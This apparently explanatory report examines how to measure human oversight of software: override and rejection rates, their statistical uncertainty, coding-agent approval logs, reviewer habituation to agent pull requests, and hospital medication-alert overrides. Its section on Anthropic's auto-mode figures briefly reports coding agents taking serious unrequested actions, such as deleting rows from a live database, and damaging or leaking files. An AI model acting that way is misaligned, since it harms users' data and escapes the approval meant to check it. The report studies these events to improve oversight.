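Suppose that 120 of the 200 requests in the example were to run tests. The operator approved all of those, and her six rejections were all among the other 80. She now ticks "always allow" for tests, and the agent repeats the same 1,000 actions. This time the rules approve 920 and she sees 80 requests. If she rejects the same six, her rejection rate rises from 3 percent to 7.5 percent, although she made the same judgement about every command.

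If she used to approve tests in two seconds and took twenty to decide on anything else, her median response time also rises from two seconds to twenty. A manager comparing the two months might conclude that she had become slower and stricter, or that the agent had got worse.

The effect can also go the other way. An operator who is tired of questions might let a type of command that she used to reject occasionally run without approval requests. She rarely rejects the remaining requests, so her rejection rate falls even though the agent does more things that she would once have stopped.

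The rate per 1,000 actions helps distinguish these cases, since it stays at 0.6 percent in the first and falls in the second. A more direct check is to compare only the types of command for which the software always asked for permission during the period. This requires knowing the permission settings in force at each request, and the result covers only part of the work, probably the part that operators consider riskiest.

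### How certain a rate is

Six rejections in 200 requests is a rate of 3 percent, but another 200 requests of the same kind might have produced three rejections or ten. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the sampling were repeated many times and a 95 percent interval calculated each time, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true rate.

The textbook version adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 0.6 to 5.4 percent. It works badly for small samples and for rates near zero, and override rates are often near zero and calculated from small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated language model scores, which are yes-or-no results, as overrides are. With 100 results, intervals that should have captured the true rate 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent of the time.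 With no yes results, the interval has zero width, as if the rate were known exactly.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which common statistics software can calculate. For an observed rate p in n decisions, with z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 6 overrides in 200 decisions, the 95 percent Wilson interval for the override rate runs from 1.4 to 6.4 percent. For an operator who rejected none of 20 requests, it runs from 0 to 16 percent. Twenty decisions are too few to tell whether she approves everything without reading or usually rejects one request in ten and happened to reject none of these.

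Even this interval assumes that the decisions are independent, which an operator's decisions seldom are. If the agent tried the same forbidden command six times in a row, the six rejections amount to one judgement. Her habits, knowledge of the code and mood also carry over from one request to the next. Two hundred decisions by one operator can give a fair picture of her, but not of how much her colleagues differ from her.

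With several operators, the analyst can measure how alike each one's decisions are. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of all variation that lies between operators. It is 0 if they all behave alike and 1 if each of them always does the same thing. When each operator makes m decisions and the correlation is ρ, the number of independent decisions that would carry the same information is

effective number = total decisions / ( 1 + (m − 1) × ρ )

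If ten operators make 20 decisions each, and decisions by the same operator have a correlation of 0.1, the 200 decisions are worth 200 / 2.9, or about 69 independent ones. The interval for a rate of 3 percent then widens to between 0.8 and 10 percent. The correlation can be much higher. Russo found a correlation of 0.39 for the time that agent pull requests took to be merged or closed, grouped by repository, after allowing for known differences between the repositories. If operators differed as much as those repositories, 200 response times would be worth about 24 independent ones.

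Published intervals often ignore this. Nachuma and Zibran give a Wilson interval of 71.0 to 72.0 percent for the share of agent pull requests that maintainers merged. The calculation treats all 33,596 as independent, although they come from 2,807 repositories with very different habits, so the interval is almost certainly too narrow. (Their regressions do allow for the grouping.)

The usual correction for related results within a group is the clustered standard error, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes as a sliding scale. It equals the ordinary standard error if the results are unrelated, and it counts each group as a single observation if they are identical. The method needs a fair number of groups, and in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered intervals also missed the true rate too often when there was little data. A team with five operators would do better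 to publish five separate rates, each with its number of decisions, than one rate with an interval that looks exact.

### Trends that pooling hides or reverses

Calculating a separate rate for each operator also helps because a pooled rate can move in the opposite direction from every operator's own rate. This can happen when a careful operator and a quick one share the work, and the quick one starts doing most of it.

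| | Careful operator | Quick operator | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 10 of 100 (10%) | 2 of 100 (2%) | 12 of 200 (6%) |
| April | 6 of 50 (12%) | 12 of 400 (3%) | 18 of 450 (4%) |

The pooled rejection rate fell by a third in April even though both operators rejected a larger share of their requests, because far more of the April requests went to the operator who rejects less. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Pooling can also hide changes. If one operator's rate falls from 10 to 2 percent while another's rises from 2 to 10, and they handle equal numbers of requests, the pooled rate stays at 6 percent.

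The reversal occurs in real behavioural data. *Averaging Gone Wrong* (2016), a study of Reddit, found that the average length of comments fell from 204 in 2008 to 176 in 2014. But when the study grouped users by the year they joined, every group that had been there for more than a year was writing longer comments in 2014 than in its first year. The average fell because newer users wrote shorter comments and kept arriving in larger numbers. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (2017) discusses this and similar cases, and advises researchers to test for the paradox and analyse the subgroups separately where they find it.

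The Reddit study also shows how an average can rise because people leave rather than because individuals change. Users who had been on the site longer posted more on average because the less active users had left, and those who stayed had posted more from the start. Data on operators could mislead in the same way. If those who approve everything soon switch to automatic approval, the operators still answering requests after six months will have a higher override rate than the original group, even if nobody has become more careful. To find out whether individuals change, the analyst needs to align operators' records by the number of requests each has already handled and follow the same people throughout.

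### A running estimate of override propensity

The rates so far describe a finished period, but a system that adapts to its operator needs an estimate it can update while running. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, propose one for robots and vehicles whose control switches between a person and software. They define *override propensity* as the likelihood that the person takes control when the software has not requested a handover.

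This definition determines the denominator. A moment counts only if the software had control and had not requested a handover, because otherwise there was nothing to override. For each step *k* of a task that the team repeats many times, the estimate is

p̂ₖ = (overrides at step k) / (runs in which an override at step k was possible)

If a person and a robot perform a task 50 times, the software might have control at step 12 without asking for help in 40 of those runs. If the person overrides it at that step in 10 of the 40, the override propensity is 25 percent. Dividing by all 50 runs would understate it at 20 percent. Because the method estimates each step separately, it can detect when a person pays more attention during a descent than afterwards.

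For changes within a single run, Banik and Hovakimyan use exponential smoothing:

new estimate = λ × old estimate + (1 − λ) × (1 if the person overrides at this step, otherwise 0)

The constant λ is between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the estimate change more slowly. With λ = 0.9 and an old estimate of 10 percent, a step without an override lowers the estimate to 9 percent, and a step with one raises it to 19 percent.

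The printed formula leaves out the condition that an override must have been possible. Suppose the person takes over and then steers for ten steps. If the system records a zero for each step, the estimate drops from 19 percent to less than 7, as though the person had become less inclined to override. To match the definition, the system should leave the estimate unchanged until the software has control again.

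The choice of λ also determines how precise the estimate is. If decisions are independent and the propensity is constant, the estimate is about as precise as a plain average of the last (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) opportunities. For λ = 0.9 that is 19, which is far too few for an operator who rejects 3 percent of requests. The estimate of her rejection rate would jump by almost ten percentage points at each rejection and then fall back towards zero. With λ = 0.99 the number rises to 199, which gives roughly the same uncertainty as the 200 requests above, but if she stopped reading, the estimate would take hundreds of requests to reflect it.

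Banik and Hovakimyan compare the estimate with a threshold that depends on the penalties to the person and the software for switching control. If the estimate is below the threshold, the system should not rely on the person to step in and might alert them instead. They tested the switching policy on a simulated drone descending to a target height, with a simulated person whose propensity to step in they set at 30, 70 and 40 percent in successive phases. They gave the policy these values, so the test does not show how well the running estimate works. They leave calibration with real operators to later research.

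Applying the method to coding agents raises the question of whether an override is possible when a supervised agent keeps working while its operator is at lunch. She still has the authority to stop it, so every step counts under Banik and Hovakimyan's definition, and her propensity to override falls during the break. Without those steps, the estimate describes how she acts when she is watching. The steps should be included when judging how well the supervision protects the customer database.

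## What the logs of coding agents show

Much of the published log evidence on how people supervise coding agents comes from Anthropic, which sells the agent it studied. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which the company published in February 2026, uses millions of interactions from Claude Code, its coding agent, and from its public API, through which other companies build agents on its models. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but on the API it can analyse only single tool calls. For privacy reasons, its researchers could not read the interactions themselves, so they had Claude, the company's language model, judge things like how complex a task was or why someone interrupted it.

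### Automatic approval and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic counts interruptions per *turn*, which starts when Claude Code begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users interrupted around 9 percent. Experienced users also used full automatic approval more often. The share of sessions using it rose from roughly 20 percent among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40 percent by 750 sessions.

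Rates of automatic approval and interruption can rise together because automatic approval leaves interruption as the only way to stop a wrong step. Suppose an operator objects to something the agent does in 20 percent of turns, and interrupts another 1 percent for unrelated reasons. She objects by rejecting the request when the agent asks for permission, and by interrupting when it doesn't. With a fifth of her turns on automatic approval, she interrupts 5 percent of turns (1 + 20 × 0.2). With two-fifths, she interrupts 9 percent (1 + 20 × 0.4), although she is no more watchful than before.

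Anthropic similarly attributes its results to a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. It adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time pushed new users towards approving every action. The people with 750 sessions were also unusually heavy users. The data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so to reach 750 sessions before the study came out in February, they had to average about five a day, including weekends. They may have supervised the agent differently from the start.

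Anthropic concludes that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight, and that the rising interruption rate indicates some form of active monitoring. That seems right for the turns they interrupted. For the other 91 percent, the log doesn't show whether the operator watched and saw nothing wrong or wasn't watching. Comparing interruption rates in sessions with and without automatic approval would help explain the rise. If experienced users interrupt more even when the agent still asks for permission, the switch to automatic approval can't fully explain it.

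The study also reports how long the agent's turns lasted. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, before declining somewhat. These durations don't measure how quickly people would react to a mistake, because a 45-minute turn shows only that nobody stopped the agent during that time.

Many interruptions are not corrections. From a sample of 500,000, Claude grouped the common reasons:

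| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

Even the top row includes interruptions that aren't overrides. If the same 32 percent applied to experienced users, they would interrupt about 3 percent of turns to correct the agent or give it missing information, compared with their overall interruption rate of 9 percent.

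A fall in interventions can be just as ambiguous. Between August and December 2025, average interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct.

Anthropic estimates that 73 percent of tool calls on its public API had a human in the loop in some way, which is a much weaker condition than a human approving the action. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for highly complex ones. Anthropic treats these estimates as upper bounds because, when it checked Claude's judgements by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved but sometimes found one who wasn't there. For example, a transcript can contain a customer's message that the agent is only sorting. The estimates could also be too low, because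 a customer's staff may review the work later, outside the traffic that Anthropic can see.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check on some of these figures. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns, close to Anthropic's rate for new users, and the rate stayed stable over the months of the study. This is compatible with the rise that Anthropic found, because new developers kept joining, so each month's sessions mixed beginners with experienced users. The two studies disagree on whether Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic found that it does, but in *SWE-chat* it asked in only about 3 percent of turns, less often than users interrupted.

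After about 46 percent of turns, a language model classified the user's next message as correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Only 59 percent of the agents' code survived into users' commits. Agents rewrote some of the rest themselves, but the largest part was code that users decided not to keep. Most objections therefore came after the agent had stopped, so a count of interruptions misses them.

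### What people approve and what they reject

In August 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Code would stop asking for most approvals by default, it published data on how users respond to these requests. Users rejected 3 percent of permission prompts and 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval. Anthropic sees this difference as a sign that many people click through permission prompts by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

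The 39 percent shows that users are willing to refuse. But a careful person has more reasons to reject a plan than a command. A plan covers a whole task in ordinary language and reflects the agent's guess about what the user wants, and rejecting it may be just a way to ask for changes. A command to run the tests offers little to disagree with, so careful reviewers might approve 97 percent of commands too. The same announcement reports an experiment in which Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would miss dangerous commands.

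The rates at which people object to a coding agent's work thus differ more than tenfold, depending on what counts as an objection:

| What users did | How often | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a permission request | 3% | Permission requests shown |
| Interrupted the agent | 4.5% to 9% | Turns |
| Rejected a plan | 39% | Plans presented |
| Objected after the agent had stopped | About 46% | Turns |

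Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave a lower approval rate, 93 percent of prompts. If both figures measure the same thing, rejections fell from 7 to 3 percent within months. Neither post gives the number of prompts, the period covered, or how Anthropic counted prompts that users dismissed without answering.

A difference in what counts as a prompt could explain the whole gap. If just one in nine of the prompts behind the earlier figure had been a plan, and people had rejected 39 percent of plans and 3 percent of other prompts, the overall rejection rate would have been 7 percent, four points higher than without plans. However, the engineering post refers to approvals for running commands and changing files, which suggests that its figure excludes plans.

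The fall in the rejection rate may also be real. The agent may have proposed fewer unwanted commands, or people may have grown more used to approving commands. Standing permissions for routine commands are a less likely explanation, since they tend to raise the rejection rate. The change in how Claude Code logs failed permission questions is also unlikely to explain the fall. It came with version 2.1.216, but the latest public version on 17 July was 2.1.205, so it could have affected at most the last three weeks before the August announcement.

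Anthropic also published figures on how many people have given standing permissions. As of June 2026:

- 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking.
- 62 percent had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that bypasses permission checks.
- 25 percent of interactive sessions started in that mode.

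Some of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5 percent of users allow any shell command to run without approval, and another 43 percent allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. The share of all active users who had effectively switched off approval for shell commands would be nearly half in the first case and about a quarter in the second.

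The 97 percent therefore describes only the requests that still reached a person. It will also be hard to compare with later figures. In auto mode, the new default, Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The requests people then see come from sessions in which something has already gone wrong repeatedly, so their rejection rate could be much higher even if they are no more careful.

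Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so, most of them from GitHub. They describe frequent approval prompts as a cause of approval fatigue, in which people approve everything blindly or switch to "YOLO mode", where the agent runs unchecked. Some agents first run a command in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and ask to run it outside if it fails there. According to Zhong and colleagues, being asked this repeatedly pushes people to switch the sandbox off altogether. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61 percent of developers who carefully reviewed most or all generated code still often approved at least one type of action without close review.

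Public reports come mostly from people who had something go wrong, so they can't show what share of users approve requests blindly. But they show that reading a request is sometimes not enough to catch a problem. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks to build a project containing malicious third-party code. The operator sees an ordinary build command. When the command runs, the hidden code reads the key she uses to log in to other machines. She could study the request for ten minutes and still approve it, and the log would show a long review time and a wrong decision.

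Anthropic's announcement also compares real sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those where the classifier decided. This is some evidence that people approve actions they should have stopped, but both percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged classifier-approved sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be equally common in both. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

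The company published all the August figures in an argument for a product change. It chose which figures to publish, and those support replacing manual approval. That is no reason to think they are false, and the company had the best access to the data. But the figures don't include response times for permission prompts, which would help show whether people read the prompts.

### Whether reviewers of pull requests become habituated

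Pull requests leave a public record of human decisions that doesn't depend on the maker of the agent. *Habituation at the Gate*, a preprint by Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), used such records to test whether reviewers become less attentive as they see more code from agents. It covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in the first seven months of 2025, and compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones.

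| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Median time from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |
| Comments on the code, per review* | 1.01 | 0.79 |

*First and last tenth of each person's reviews.

About half of the reviewers (52 percent) became more approving, and 28 percent became less approving. Most reviews in the sample only commented, neither approving the change nor requesting changes, so an approval rate of 30 percent does not mean that reviewers rejected the other 70 percent. Formal requests for changes also became rarer. Yu and colleagues report a fall from 11.2 to 5.6 percent, but they give the same figures for the first and last tenth of reviews. The averages for the first and second halves would be about 9 and 7 percent.

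Yu and colleagues think habituation fits these results best. They reason that reviewers who had learned from experience to trust the agents would approve more but inspect the code as closely as before, whereas these reviewers approved more and commented less. They interpret the longer latency as more time in the queue and less time reading. They acknowledge that they cannot establish the cause.

To check whether reviewers had become more lenient with everyone, the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of pull requests written by people in the same repositories. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' work in 30.7 percent of reviews and people's work in 37.8 percent. By June, the rate for people's work had fallen to 29.1 percent, and the rate for agents' work was about 10 points higher. In July, the rate for agents' work was 41.7 percent, but the rate for people's work was based on only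 207 reviews. General leniency would have raised both rates, so it is an unlikely explanation. However, the comparison uses monthly totals and doesn't follow the same reviewers over time. Although 728 reviewers appear in both sets of reviews, only 26 had reviewed agents' work often enough in both periods to allow that.

The comparison with human pull requests doesn't rule out better code as the explanation, because an improvement in the agents would also raise their approval rate and leave the human rate unchanged. The study's four main agents all received updates in 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. They point out that the typical pull request did not get smaller, but a change of the same size can contain fewer mistakes. They also fitted a regression for each reviewer, predicting approval from the number of past reviews and the date, and found that the number of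 past reviews mattered more. This is weak evidence, since half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer and both predictors increase with every review. Among people who had reviewed several agents, approval rates rose similarly for three agents, which counts against an improvement in only one agent as the explanation but not against improvements in all of them.

A drop in comments doesn't show whether reviewers are reading less carefully either, because better code gives them less to comment on. And since most reviews that don't approve a change consist of comments, a reviewer who approves more will usually comment less, however carefully they read. This probably explains part of the strong correlation the preprint reports between rising approval rates and falling comments. Among reviewers whose approval rate hardly changed, the number of comments did not fall. The number of comments on approved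 changes of similar size and quality would be more informative.

Longer queues may explain the rise in latency, as Yu and colleagues suggest. They measure from when the pull request opens, so their figures include time in the queue and can include time when the agent is still working. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial technology start-up, notes the same problem with its own figures, because a pull request may be opened before it is ready for review. Latency could therefore have risen from 3.9 to 13.5 hours whether reviewers read more, less or the same amount.

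Repeat reviews of the same pull request could produce all three trends. Suppose a reviewer looks at a change four hours after it opens and leaves two comments. The agent fixes both problems, and ten hours later the reviewer approves the new version without comment. The data then contain a first review with two comments, no approval and a latency of four hours, and a second with no comments, an approval and a latency of 14 hours. A person's first review can't be a return visit, but later ones often are. If return visits make up a larger share of the later reviews, approval and latency will rise and comments will fall, even though the reviewer is just as attentive. Yu and colleagues count reviews, not pull requests, and give no separate results for first visits. They could test this explanation with their existing data by analyzing only each reviewer's first review of each pull request.

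The preprint gives good evidence that people approved agents' code more often as they gained experience with it, mainly for GitHub's Copilot, the only agent for which the rise is statistically clear on its own. It doesn't show that they let more faults through; showing that would require checking the code they approved.

### How long people take to answer

No public log study appears to report how long people take to answer a coding agent's permission requests. The paper *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026) notes that no study had even looked at how developers decide on individual requests as they arise. Any organisation that exports Claude Code's traces could publish the response times.

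The closest public measure is how long people take to send their next message. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed an earlier, smaller release of the University of Washington data, with logs from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex. The median gap before a person's next message was 1.4 minutes, and 90 percent of gaps were 20.6 minutes or shorter. The mean was 46.7 minutes because some sessions stayed open overnight or for days. Together, the gaps made up 92 percent of total session time. Capping each gap at one hour lowered that share to 64 percent.

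Such a gap begins when the agent has finished, so there is often no request to answer. The person may be reading the result, testing it, thinking about the next task or doing something else. A permission prompt that needs one click could get a much faster response, or a slower one if the person didn't expect it and had left the room.

The same data could provide something closer to a real response time. Claude Code has a tool called AskUserQuestion, which the agent uses to ask the user a question and wait for the reply. Zhu and colleagues report that these calls can take minutes, but they don't give the figures in their text. They have released the time stamps, so another researcher could calculate how long the replies took. However, these questions are about the task, and people may treat them differently from requests for permission.

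For Codex, end-to-end time exceeded internal time by more than about ten seconds in 1 percent of tool calls, so people can have delayed at most about 2,500 of the 253,000 calls by more than that.

*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examines a larger set of records, covering 35,037 sessions of a coding agent over 24 hours of real use. In the median session, the model and its tools were working only 20 percent of the time. Most idle periods lasted between one and ten minutes, but these records can't isolate waits for approval either, because the idle periods also include waits for new instructions and for other agents to finish. Long idle periods can raise costs. The service deleted a session's processed text from fast storage after five minutes, so replying after six minutes instead of four forced the model to process the text again, which could make the next step considerably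 more expensive. This reprocessing happened at least once in 59 percent of sessions and accounted for an estimated 31.5 percent of the total cost.

Pull requests have public time stamps for both the proposal and the decision, but these don't always measure how long a person took to decide. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to fix slow software, found that accepted fixes closed after a median of 1.2 hours and rejected ones after a median of 24.3 hours. This twentyfold difference doesn't reliably measure human decision time, because the agent Devin closes its own pull requests when nobody has responded for some time. Devin closed most of its slowest rejected pull requests itself, often without any reply from a person. In those cases, the recorded time depends on Devin's inactivity rule, and the log contains no human decision.

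## What records from hospitals, welfare offices and insurers show

Hospitals, public agencies and insurers were recording how their staff responded to software long before coding agents existed. Not all of this software is AI. Most medication alerts follow fixed rules, such as a warning when a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient with a recorded allergy to it. The American health insurer Cigna checks some claims against a list of the tests it accepts for each diagnosis. The child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses statistical models trained on past cases. All three raise the same measurement problem, because a person makes the final decision and the record must show whether they used their own judgment.

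| System | How it works | What an override is |
|---|---|---|
| Medication alerts | Rules from a drug database | The prescriber goes ahead despite the warning |
| Allegheny County's screening tool | Models trained on past cases | Staff decide against the investigation it calls for |
| Cigna's PxDx | A list that matches procedures to diagnoses | A doctor refuses to sign a denial |
| Lavender, used by the Israeli army | Machine learning according to press reports, a database according to the army | An officer rejects a proposed target |

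A doctor overrides a medication alert by going ahead with the order that triggered it, whereas an operator overrides a coding agent by refusing an action it proposes. Someone who clicks through without reading will therefore have an override rate near 100 percent with medication alerts and near zero with a coding agent.

### Medication alerts and appropriate overrides

*Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2018) covers three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Staff overrode 73.3 percent of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Across all alert types, reviewers judged about 60 percent of overrides appropriate. The share was 98 percent for duplicate-drug alerts but only 2.2 percent for alerts suggesting a different drug because of a patient's kidney function.

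Intensive care has higher override rates. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, staff in six intensive care units overrode 88.5 percent of 24,231 medication alerts between July 2016 and April 2017. The rate depended heavily on the type of alert:

| Type of alert | Override rate |
|---|---|
| Dose too high or low for the patient's kidneys | 97.1% |
| Other dose warnings | 96.8% |
| Drug interaction | 91.9% |
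| Drug allergy | 83.6% |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 2.3% |

Two pharmacists checked 2,448 of these overrides against the patients' charts, and a physician helped settle disagreements. They judged 81.6 percent appropriate. Staff overrode warnings about older patients least often, but those overrides were the most likely to be judged inappropriate (18 of the 21 checked). The override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether staff were right to override the alerts.

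Other work in intensive care had similar findings. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, describes a review of more than 47,000 overridden alerts. The review found that the vast majority of overrides were appropriate, and identified seven cases in which a drug harmed a patient. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides* reports that almost 90 percent of overrides were appropriate for warnings that a dose, most often of insulin, exceeded the maximum.

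One reason for such high override rates is that many hospital alerts are of little use. When Brigham and Women's replaced its own record system with a commercial one in May 2015, the number of alerts rose about fivefold, and staff began to override some types much more often. The hospital had tailored the old system's alerts over years, while the new system warned about routine doses of potassium and magnesium. Staff may therefore have overridden these alerts more often without becoming any less careful.

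Some overrides appear to have harmed patients. In the six intensive care units, there were 16.5 cases of definite or possible harm per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The people who assessed harm did not know whether an override had been judged appropriate, which makes the difference more convincing. But 52 of the 56 cases were only possible harm, such as confusion that either the drug or the illness could have caused.

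### What reviewers mean by "appropriate"

These percentages depend on the reviewers' criteria. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) examined alerts from six intensive care units at a large academic hospital in 2016. Staff overriding an alert could choose a reason from a menu, and they chose "Inaccurate warning" for 268 of 26,501 overrides. Reviewers checked the 93 of these that concerned doses, allergies or drug interactions. They judged 66 percent appropriate, including 40 of the 48 allergy overrides but none of the 15 interaction overrides.

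The Boston figures imply that at least three-quarters of the interaction overrides checked there were appropriate, even if every inappropriate override concerned an interaction. Chance can't easily explain the gap between that and the "Inaccurate warning" study's none in 15, since the Wilson interval for the latter reaches only 20 percent. The criteria probably explain much of it. The "Inaccurate warning" study counted an override as inappropriate if the interaction put the patient at any risk of harm, however rare. Most of the 15 alerts concerned drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, which intensive care staff watch for on a monitor. A doctor who accepts that risk and keeps watching may be making a sensible decision, even though the warning was accurate and the doctor gave the wrong reason for overriding it.

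Reviewers in both studies agreed with each other more than 90 percent of the time, so they applied their criteria consistently, though the criteria themselves could still be wrong.

A hospital can also judge overrides by whether a pharmacist would recommend a change. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions at a large teaching hospital from 2019 to 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2 percent of the alerts. Pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2 percent of them, and prescribers accepted 79.2 percent of those recommendations. By this measure nearly all the overrides were acceptable, though a pharmacist may not raise a minor risk that a strict reviewer would count. One pair of blood-thinning drugs caused almost half of the alerts, so a single rule change could have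 altered the hospital's override rate considerably.

The reasons that staff enter are a weak substitute for expert review. In three months, 73 pharmacists overrode 93,010 alerts and gave the reason "Clinician Reviewed" for 89.4 percent of them. The phrase is a self-report made with one click, and it doesn't say what the clinician reviewed or concluded. For severe interactions between drugs that patients should never take together, the pharmacists added a written explanation to only 1.2 percent of overrides. (The 93,010 also can't be turned into an override rate without the number of alerts that they accepted.)

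### How long alerts stay open

*Alert dwell time* is the time between when an alert appears and when the prescriber dismisses it. McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues (2015), in *Alert dwell time*, calculated it from three years of hospital logs for 25,965 drug-interaction alerts that interrupted the prescriber's work. The median was 8 seconds. Because the prescriber is already using the screen when the alert appears, there is usually almost no queue time, so dwell time is closer to review time than most measures of response latency are. But the longest dwell time was 4,913 seconds (82 minutes), presumably because the prescriber had left or turned to something else.

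McDaniel and colleagues found that resident physicians, who are still in specialist training, kept alerts open longer than other prescribers did. Dwell time, the time an alert stays open, was shorter for the ten most frequent alerts than for alerts that occurred only once. Neither result shows whether prescribers who took longer made better decisions.

Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019) found even shorter times in a larger study of other alerts, *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, which analysed 1.2 million pop-up alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics over 17 months. They excluded dwell times over ten minutes and drug-interaction alerts, for which the system had no accurate times.

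| | Hospital patients | Clinic patients |
|---|---|---|
| Median dwell time | 2.4 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| Closed in under 2 seconds | 26% | 9% |
| Closed in under 3 seconds | 67% | 39% |
| Median for patient-safety alerts | 5.2 seconds | 5.3 seconds |

The totals in the same study give mean times of about 4 seconds in hospital and 7 seconds in clinics, so a minority of alerts stayed open much longer than the median. (Elias and colleagues also give an overall median of 2.2 seconds, which must be an error, because a pooled median can't be lower than the medians of both groups.)

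Three seconds is often too short to read an alert. One of the most common alerts at Duke used 36 words to ask for the patient's weight, which would take about nine seconds to read at an ordinary speed. The median response time for alerts of that kind was 2.1 seconds in hospital. But a doctor who has seen the message fifty times can recognise it from its shape and may know exactly what it asks. Elias and colleagues acknowledge this, but think staff responded out of habit to many of the alerts they closed in under two seconds. For hospital patients, the median was 2.2 seconds when staff accepted an alert and 2.5 seconds when they cancelled it, so response time barely distinguishes agreement from refusal.

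The effort needed to close an alert matters more. Hospital alerts that required staff to type a reply or choose one from a list stayed open for a median of 7.1 seconds. Some of the extra time goes into finding and clicking the answer rather than thinking. The study found that patient-safety alerts stayed open longest, but this is hard to interpret because they were also more likely to require such a reply. They were also rarer than the others, so staff may have needed more time because the messages were less familiar.

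Elias and colleagues could follow one alert from its introduction. Clinic staff saw it when a patient had uncontrolled blood pressure and were asked to explain what they planned to do. The median dwell time was 10 seconds in the first two months, fell to 6 in the third and then stayed there. Staff may have stopped reading the text or learned where to find the right answer in the list. To tell which, the researchers would have needed to know whether the answers also got worse.

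Repetition can shorten dwell time even without years of practice. In an experiment, 127 university students completed 60 prescribing tasks each, with few, some or many alerts. Those who saw few alerts spent a median of 15.6 seconds on each alert, compared with 10.8 and 10.2 seconds for the other groups. Whether most of the alerts were relevant made no difference. This supports the idea that frequency itself reduces the time people give to an alert, though students treating imaginary patients have less reason to be careful than doctors.

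Staff's actions after an alert can be more informative than how long it stays open. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* followed 616 alerts that doctors could open when they chose. Doctors immediately opened the patient's record after 33.8 percent of them. The share was 54.8 percent for alerts that recommended a medication and 28.1 percent for those that only gave information. Alerts that did not lead straight to the record stayed on display for a median of 15 seconds, several times longer than the pop-ups at Duke did. For a coding agent, the equivalent evidence would be whether the operator opened the affected file before approving a command.

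### Measuring alert fatigue

Hospitals often attribute high override rates and short dwell times to alert fatigue, in which staff who see too many alerts, or irrelevant ones, dismiss them without enough thought. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) searched 22 systematic reviews for ways to measure it. Only one review gave a rule for deciding whether fatigue was present, and that rule used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue.

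Most reviews reported the number of alerts, the override rate or the acceptance rate, and only three reported how many overrides were inappropriate. None of the common measures can identify fatigue. Staff may stay attentive when they get many alerts if the alerts are useful, and a high override rate may mean that staff read a few alerts and found them useless. Ray and colleagues looked only at reviews, so individual studies may contain definitions of fatigue that the reviews left out, but if researchers had agreed on a definition, the reviews would probably have used it.

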